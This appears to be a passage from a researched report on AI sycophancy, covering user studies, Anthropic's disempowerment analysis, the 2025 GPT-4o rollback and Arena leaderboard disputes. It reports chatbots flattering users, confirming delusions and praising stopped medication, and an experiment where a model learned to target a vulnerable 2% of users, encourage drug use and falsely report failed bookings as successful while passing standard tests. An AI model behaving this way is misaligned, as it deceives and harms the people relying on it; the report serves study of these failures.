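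Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a kind of sycophancy that is harder to check, in which the chatbot approves of what the user has done. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of the answers that took a clear position, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

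The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives.

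The table shows the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, except for trust, which was rated from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
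| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation, or changing something about oneself. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

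A warm tone made no significant difference to these judgments. Participants trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain this effect.

The harm is clearest in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had judged that the participant was at fault. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, regardless of what had happened (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the disapproving chatbot was the misleading one. A person who was in the right may also have good reason not to apologize.

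The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because the team found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Each participant saw only approving or only condemning replies, so nobody chose between the two. The higher ratings for approving replies don't establish that people would prefer flattery to a balanced answer. People might notice flattery more easily in a pairwise vote, where they see a fawning answer next to a balanced one.

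The ratings are still a problem for training. Approving replies scored only 9% to 15% higher on quality, but as with formatting, training can turn users' mild preference into a strong habit in the model. One GPT-4o update flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it in 2025.

### How users rated real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgments that aren't their own, or leads them to act against their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the team mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to be disempowering.

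Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. More than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of people's ratings on a four-level scale. Anthropic's summary of the study reports severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems.

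In one group of severe cases, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In another group, it wrote romantic messages word for word, and users came back for the next line after each reply.

To see what users thought of such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of such exchanges that got a thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations.

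| Type of distortion | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The second column is the closest the study comes to measuring how users felt later, though nobody asked them to rate the same conversation again. It covers different conversations, in which users said or implied that they had already adopted the chatbot's judgment or acted on its advice. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Low ratings were to be expected, because the researchers looked for expressions of regret when identifying these cases. The column also leaves out users who regretted the advice but never returned to say so.

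People who had come to believe something false kept giving good ratings, and most showed no regret. A conspiracy theorist has no reason to feel let down by a chatbot that agrees with him.

The comparison doesn't show that users liked these conversations because they were disempowering. People who tell a chatbot their troubles may be more grateful for any reply, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe how the same person would have rated a more challenging one. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The pattern held across subjects, so a different mix of topics doesn't explain it. The researchers also found that disempowering potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but they couldn't separate changes in Claude from changes in who left ratings and what they discussed. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its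 models to the next.

### Training on the approval of susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested what might happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used language models to play the users, because experimenting on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked with the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the ratings it received.

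The team built four kinds of conversation in which bad behavior could earn approval. In one, a user in a therapy-like chat wanted encouragement to use drugs or commit violence. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. The other two involved political opinions and advice about a risky choice. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme political views.

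In the first version of the therapy chats, every simulated user rewarded encouragement, which isn't realistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a population in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from personal details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful behavior while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

A short calculation shows why such a small minority is enough. Let $q$ be the share of susceptible users. Suppose that encouragement raises a susceptible user's approval by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$. The change in average approval is

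$$qg - (1-q)l \ \text{ if the chatbot encourages everyone,} \qquad qg \ \text{ if it encourages only the susceptible.}$$

When $q$ is 2% and $g$ equals $l$, encouraging everyone lowers average approval by $0.96g$, so training would discourage it. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises average approval by $0.02g$. However small that group is, approval still rises, provided that the chatbot can tell who belongs to it.

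The usual safeguards worked poorly. In one test, the harmful behavior hardly declined even when 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about its failures and instead began talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble conversations with those users.

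This targeting requires the rater to be the person in the conversation. A paid annotator who rates a stranger's chat reveals nothing about themselves to the chatbot, so the chatbot can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This somewhat supports Schulman's suspicion that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a susceptible minority of users, but it can't show how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, and they acknowledge that the setup for risky choices was unrealistic. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta also combine thumbs ratings with other signals.

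Sharma and colleagues later tested a more realistic reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answer that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger groups of these answers. If the reward model favored disempowering answers, they should have been picked more often as the groups grew, but the rate barely changed.

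Anthropic's other training goals may therefore offset much of the incentive in raw user ratings, though they did not make the reward model avoid such answers. The result is approximate because the prompts were artificial and the model that labeled the answers was inconsistent. It sometimes labeled the same advice differently when the answer added a phrase like "but you know best".

### Approval now and approval on reflection

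Many researchers conclude that developers shouldn't treat approval in the moment as a measure of what is good for users. Cheng and colleagues point out that people ask for advice partly to hear a view other than their own. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, and in the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, those who saw the adviser as more objective were also more affected by its flattery. If people like a biased reply because they think it is impartial, their rating is based on a mistake. The regret of users who sent messages Claude wrote also supports the researchers' conclusion. So do two randomized trials that Sharma and colleagues cite, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use of AI.

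The opposing argument is that adults are entitled to decide what kind of help they want. Anthropic acknowledges that users took an active part in the conversations it studied. They asked what to do, asked for scripts, and usually accepted what they got. Sharma and colleagues concede that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, as people also do with doctors and mentors. They also warn that a chatbot that replaces a user's values with its own disempowers that user, even if the aim is to help. A company that overrides its users' preferences for their own good could do this to millions of people at once, and it may also have commercial or legal reasons for what it calls safety.

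The strength of this reply depends on who could be harmed. It has little force when someone wants help hurting another person, because the victim did not consent. It is also weak, though less so, when a user asks about a quarrel. The user enjoys hearing that they were right, but the friend or partner who might have received an apology has no say in the answer. The reply is much stronger for erotic fiction or a blunt opinion on religion, where the user is usually the only person affected.

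Waiting for users to reconsider their approval isn't enough when an answer supports a false belief. Some of Claude's users remained satisfied after acting on a delusion, so a survey a month later might have recorded the same approval. Someone has to check the facts, and an expert can often do so without imposing any values. An assistant can respect a person's choices without confirming their false belief that the police are following them. Sharma and colleagues add that when someone is in an acute crisis, their immediate safety should come before concerns about their independence.

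The hardest cases are decisions that depend on the user's values, such as whether to leave a partner or give up a career. No expert can look up the right answer, so the user's own later view is probably the best evidence of whether the advice was good. Asking users to rate the advice again weeks or months after an initial thumbs-up would show whether they still endorsed it.

A chatbot could ask what matters to the user before recommending anything, or ask whether they want a verdict at all. This avoids both flattery and paternalism, but it tends to get lower ratings. HH-RLHF annotators preferred direct advice to clarifying questions by 7 points, and users of Meta's AI characters showed a similar preference in their thumbs ratings.

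## What happened when ChatGPT's users and its expert testers disagreed?

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users in the trial liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought something was wrong. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people so much. The testers had good reason for their doubts. Ordinary users also objected loudly after the release, so the disagreement was not simply between experts and the public.

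### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small changes separately, then combined them into a single model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the April decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* for the *New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. The standout was a version staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, the product team considered how often people returned an important measure of success.

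HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off to them. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account. It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. The difference matters because managers can more easily overrule testers who are vaguely uneasy than testers who have named a specific problem.

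OpenAI's model specification already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests that a model had to pass before launch measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The update had good scores and a successful trial, and the only evidence against it was the testers' subjective impressions. OpenAI launched it because the trial users had liked it, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

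### The rollback

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints started at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Other replies were more alarming. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when a user reported having stopped their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

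By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. The full rollback started on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a late-March version that staff called GG. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The rollback removed the most flattering version but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder one.

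### Which causes did OpenAI establish?

OpenAI published its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It said without hedging that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become supportive but disingenuous as a result. OpenAI was more careful about the cause in its longer post-mortem of May 2.

| Claim in the post-mortem | How firmly OpenAI put it |
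|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Fact |
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | Fact |
| OpenAI launched because trial users liked the update | Fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| Thumbs ratings amplified the shift toward agreeable answers | "Likely" |
| The changes to user feedback, memory and fresher data each played a part | "May have", in an "early assessment" |
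| ChatGPT's memory of past chats makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the rollback, OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company has not published that analysis.

The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Georgetown Law's brief quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday to soften the flattery, which suggests that the prompt could influence the flattery, but not that it had caused it.

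OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. This is plausible, because training can magnify small differences in reward, as it does with formatting. Let $d$ be the total reward for a flattering answer minus the total reward for a candid one. Under the same assumptions as in the formatting example, the odds of a flattering answer after training are

$$e^{d/\beta}.$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and $d$ is −0.4, so the trained chatbot flatters about 2% of the time. Now suppose that three changes each raise $d$ by 0.2, either by rewarding what users like or by diluting a reward that discourages flattery. The chatbot flatters 12% of the time with any one of these changes, 50% with two, and 88% with all three. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone who tested each change separately could see mostly candid answers and approve all three.

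### Training on millions of choices

According to the post-mortem, OpenAI added the thumbs reward in April. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that OpenAI's use of mass preference signals went well beyond that update. They write that an internal shift toward user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

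The blogger ziyunli quotes more details from their article. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of these votes. People involved in the training said the company called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

Even if users answered only one in ten of these requests, OpenAI could gather more votes in a few days than Arena had in total by January 2024. But more votes would not correct for a taste for flattery that users share.

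The votes also seem to have done little for the model's abilities. According to the same passages, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates because the model was so popular, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

Arena's scores fit this account. *The Fate of GPT-4o*, a blog post by Coagulopath, reports a rating of 1360 for the November 2024 version, then the newest, compared with 1285 for the original GPT-4o. With a 75-point lead, the newer version would be expected to win about 61% of votes between the two. Controlling for style lowered its rating by about 50 points, but it stayed in first place because its closest rivals fell too. The blogger concluded that OpenAI was pursuing votes rather than ability, but this was speculation,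 and a style that users prefer can be a real improvement.

The post-mortem lists side-by-side preferences among the measures used in A/B tests and does not mention LUPO. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, OpenAI used the same kind of preference to help train GPT-4o and to help decide whether to release each update. Such a test is a weak check on flattery, because a model that has learned to please users will probably please the users in the test too.

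### Why the trial and the public disagreed

Users in the A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it within a day or two. The two groups probably differed in who they were as well as in what they saw.

Users in the trial saw only their own conversations and didn't know what OpenAI had changed. Being called a genius may be pleasant if you think something you wrote prompted it. Once the update was public, people could see ChatGPT praising everyone, even for deliberately terrible ideas, and the praise became worthless. People may also enjoy flattery at first and find it irritating within days, although OpenAI has not published ratings that would show this.

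The people who complained were not a random sample either, since they included people who follow chatbots closely enough to notice an update that OpenAI had hardly announced. How the average user rated HH over that weekend is unknown. OpenAI said it had monitored usage and feedback, but it did not release the figures.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for harm that developed over the spring and summer, and the cases do not show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. But people who talked to ChatGPT for many hours every day would have looked like satisfied customers in OpenAI's figures for return visits.

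OpenAI already had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In late 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use was not necessarily the cause, since loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the return rate as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, which is surely true of most users.

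A/B tests are also poor at detecting harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 such users. Even if all 70 switched from approving of the chatbot to disapproving of it, overall approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said in its post-mortem that it would treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try updates before release. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

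In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Ratings collected later could reveal advice that users came to regret, but not false beliefs that they were still happy with.

Outsiders could do little to check these promises. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's brief noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. Researchers told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix, and that fully solving it would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

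### The protest over GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate everything a user said and more likely to challenge delusions. The Hungarian news article *Egy korszak véget ér* (PCWPlus) reports OpenAI's own measurements. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. In early data from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

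Many users called the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work and other uses to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The protest was therefore partly about losing a familiar tool at short notice, and users who wanted warmth didn't necessarily want flattery.

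Surge AI, the data-labeling company, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 and found that its evaluators had no strong preference. They chose GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, with 9% ties. Surge AI described GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional".

A nearly even split can occur alongside a fierce protest, because a pairwise vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. Someone who slightly prefers GPT-5 counts as much as someone grieving for GPT-4o. Protests, by contrast, draw only people with strong feelings. The users who complained of too much flattery in April may well have been different people from those who complained of too little warmth in August.

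### What the clinicians judged

OpenAI's testers in April were model designers, experts in how ChatGPT should behave. For conversations about mental illness, suicide and emotional dependence, the company worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, as described in its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). These clinicians wrote ideal answers, analyzed ChatGPT's responses, rated their safety and advised on the approach. An updated GPT-5 that drew on this work became ChatGPT's default on October 3, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

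Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 conversations in each of the three areas. The table shows both sets of results.

| Subject | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers, new GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Automated test: answers short of the desired behavior, earlier GPT-5 and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
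| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 answers) | 73% and 8% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 answers) | 23% and 9% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% (507 answers) | 50% and 3% |

The automated tests showed much larger improvements than the clinicians' reviews did. On severe symptoms, undesired answers fell by 89% in the automated test but by 39% in the reviews. The automated test used the earlier GPT-5 as its baseline, while the clinicians used GPT-4o. This makes the gap more surprising, because GPT-4o was supposedly worse and so left more room for improvement. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to measure its progress, while clinicians may have noticed faults that the guides left out. The two methods may also have used different conversations.

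Two clinicians judging whether an answer was desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Ordinary Arena voters agreed with graduate students about as often, although the clinicians were judging much harder cases. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, would be about 0.4 to 0.5 if half the answers were undesirable, but about 0.1 to 0.3 if only one in five were.

Even so, a fall of 39% to 52% over hundreds of answers is too large to dismiss as a few clinicians' taste. However, OpenAI chose the clinicians and published the results itself. It also chose conversations that were likely to draw out bad answers, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT gives such answers in ordinary use.

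### "Better use of user signals"

After the clinicians' work, OpenAI still had not settled how warm ChatGPT should be. In mid-October, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and it began letting users choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to four employees who described his message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he said the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

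In early December, Altman declared a "code red". Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, according to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). Altman told staff to put other projects aside for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues explain that these signals included one-click feedback from users, as distinct from professionals' evaluations of the chatbot's answers. Altman also wanted OpenAI to top rankings such as Arena, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

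Eight months earlier, OpenAI had blamed its worst product failure partly on this kind of signal. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now enjoy the benefits, since user signals had considerably increased ChatGPT's daily users. These positions may be consistent, because a company with a good test for sycophancy can train on users' ratings and reject any model that flatters too much. But that approach catches only the faults the company tests for, and in April OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

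OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later in December, but the release isn't evidence of what the memo achieved. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the model had been in development for months and that the timing of its release was not directly related to the code red.

### Tone and feedback in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day and that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were distressed enough to build their own versions.

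The 0.1% figure probably understates the demand. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). If the figure is a share of all users, most of those counted couldn't choose it. It is also a share of people, so it doesn't measure how much those who chose the model cared about it.

Several later updates adjusted ChatGPT's manner. In January, OpenAI promised to reduce needless refusals and preachy answers, which users had complained about. In mid-March, it changed GPT-5.3 to cut what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…", TechRound reported. Such phrases invite another message, so training that rewarded the model for keeping people chatting could have encouraged them, though this is only a guess.

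OpenAI followed with a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May, and promised shorter answers and a more natural tone (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). About four weeks later, the company released a revised version because the first had been "too bullet pilled", as a research lead put it, apparently joking about its overuse of bullet points. She added that the new version was better on sycophancy and factual accuracy (Thurrott, *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*). In late June, another update made it "more fun to talk to", according to Gangwar's *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (2026).

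OpenAI also found a use for user feedback that carries less risk of rewarding flattery. It collected difficult conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then tested new models on them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on these conversations. Users only help to find doubtful answers, so OpenAI needs some other way to establish which claims are wrong. The method misses errors that no user notices.

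In another case, OpenAI used users' preferences to check whether a safety measure made ordinary answers worse, not to decide whether the measure was needed. It was testing safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that emerge gradually over a conversation. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers with and without them.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much weight thumbs ratings or pairwise votes now get in training, or whether it has found a way to reward long-term satisfaction. In October 2026, it reorganized its model specification around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

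TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, reported that Reddit users were divided over whether ChatGPT still flatters its users. Some thought it was as sycophantic as ever, but the writer's five informal tests suggested otherwise. Such tests would catch obvious praise more easily than a subtle habit of taking the user's side.

### What one company's case can show

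HH shows that a model can score well on standard tests and be liked by users in a trial, yet still not be ready for release. But one case can't show how often expert testers are right when they disagree with users.

To estimate that, someone would need a record of every launch, including those that went well, but companies write post-mortems about failures. If OpenAI's model designers had said that 20 earlier candidates felt off, and 19 of those had turned out fine, their warning about HH would have been much less persuasive at the time. It might still have been worth heeding, since a few weeks' delay does less harm than a failure seen by 500 million people a week.

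The case also can't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and rolled them back together. A direct test would train the same model with and without the thumbs reward, then compare how often each version flattered people. OpenAI may have done something like this when its teams examined HH, but outsiders have only its hedged conclusions and the accounts of employees, many of them anonymous. By November 2025 the company also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which gave it a strong reason to discuss causes carefully.

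## How far has a public leaderboard shaped the models companies release?

Arena has very probably influenced which model versions some companies put forward, and it has given them data to train on. Outsiders can't tell how much of a finished chatbot's behavior comes from this. The public evidence is one large audit, a few experiments and an embarrassing episode at Meta, and many of the people arguing about it have money at stake.

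### Why companies care about their rank

Arena's ranking affects funding, product launches and publicity, according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Google's chief scientist has cited a high Arena score as proof of a successful release, and Sam Altman wanted OpenAI to top such rankings.

Small gains are worth having because the leading models are close. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model would win only 58% of votes against the twentieth. That is a lead of about 56 rating points, or about three per place, so a slight change in how a model writes could move it several places.

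Arena also affects developers who never submit a model to it. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) points out that the makers of automatic benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard defended these benchmarks by showing that their rankings closely match Arena's. Anyone who tunes a model on them is partly tuning it to the preferences of Arena's voters.

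Arena's voters are an unusual group. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by subject and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. A company that tunes its models for Arena is therefore tuning them largely for software developers.

### An audit and Arena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They complained mainly that a few companies could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta in Arena's image section.

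An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on the leaderboard on November 14, 2024, a new GPT-4o took it on November 20, and another Gemini took it back the next day. Companies seldom develop a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

Arena published a reply that accepted some of the recommendations and disputed several of the claims.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
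|---|---|---|
| Who can test in private | A few favored companies; no academic lab did so in early 2025 | Any developer, if there is capacity; the policy has been public since March 2024, and Cohere tested nine models |
| Gain from publishing the best of many variants | Up to about 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive |
| The same model entered twice | Scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between | The margins of error overlap |
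| Open models' share | 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models |
| How often a model appears | In up to 34% of a day's battles for Google and OpenAI, but 3.3% for the startup Reka | The best models appear more often to give users a better experience |
| Retired models | Arena had quietly retired 205 models but listed only 47 | Arena will mark the models it retires |
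| Training on Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, so it isn't Arena |

The dispute over open models' share of the data is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from those that publish only their weights, which received 29.7% of the data. The two groups combined received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Google and OpenAI together received about 40%.

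Both sides may be right about access, because a rule that is open to every developer still favors the companies that know how to use it. Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models, but in its reply it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only when they asked Arena why their own model appeared so rarely.

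### How much does picking the best of several inflate a score?

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose a company enters ten candidates, each with a true rating of 1300, and each gets 1,000 votes, the minimum at which Arena reports a private result. If the contests are about even, chance typically moves a candidate's win rate by 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. Most of the ten scores will fall between 1278 and 1322, and the highest will average 1317. By publishing that one, the company gains an average of 17 points without improving anything.

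For $N$ equal candidates with $n$ votes each, the expected gain is approximately

$$c_N \cdot \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $c_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Equal candidates | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
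| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The last figure is close to the 11 points that Arena calculated for the same case. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gave much larger gains because they assumed that the candidates varied more, and their paper reports the result inconsistently (about 100 points for ten variants in one place, about 50 for twenty in another). Arena has the stronger argument, but a gain of 17 points would still move a model up about six places among the leading models.

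The test with identical models also fits the calculation. Two copies with 1,000 votes each would differ by about 12 points on average, and the two that Singh and colleagues entered differed by 17. Arena is right that this gap is ordinary statistical noise, but a company exploits that noise when it keeps the higher score.

New votes gradually remove the inflation. If the ranking keeps the original 1,000 votes and adds 2,000 new ones, a 17-point gain shrinks to about 6 points. In its reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

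Choosing among candidates that really differ has a more lasting effect. Suppose the ten candidates' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The top scorer will average about 35 points above the group, with 8 due to luck and 27 to a real difference. The 8 points fade, but the 27 remain because voters do prefer that candidate.

Arena regards this as a benefit because a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on why the winning candidate won. If the ten candidates differ mainly in how much formatting and flattery they use, the company will pick one that uses a lot of both. OpenAI chose the flattering GPT-4o update in much the same way, using its own A/B tests.

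### A ranking that gives duplicates no advantage

Hays and colleagues have proposed a way to stop companies from gaining an advantage by entering near-identical models. They argue that each copy gets its own random set of votes, so the company benefits from the luckiest one. In simulations based on Arena's data, some models rose substantially in the rankings when their makers entered one or a few copies.

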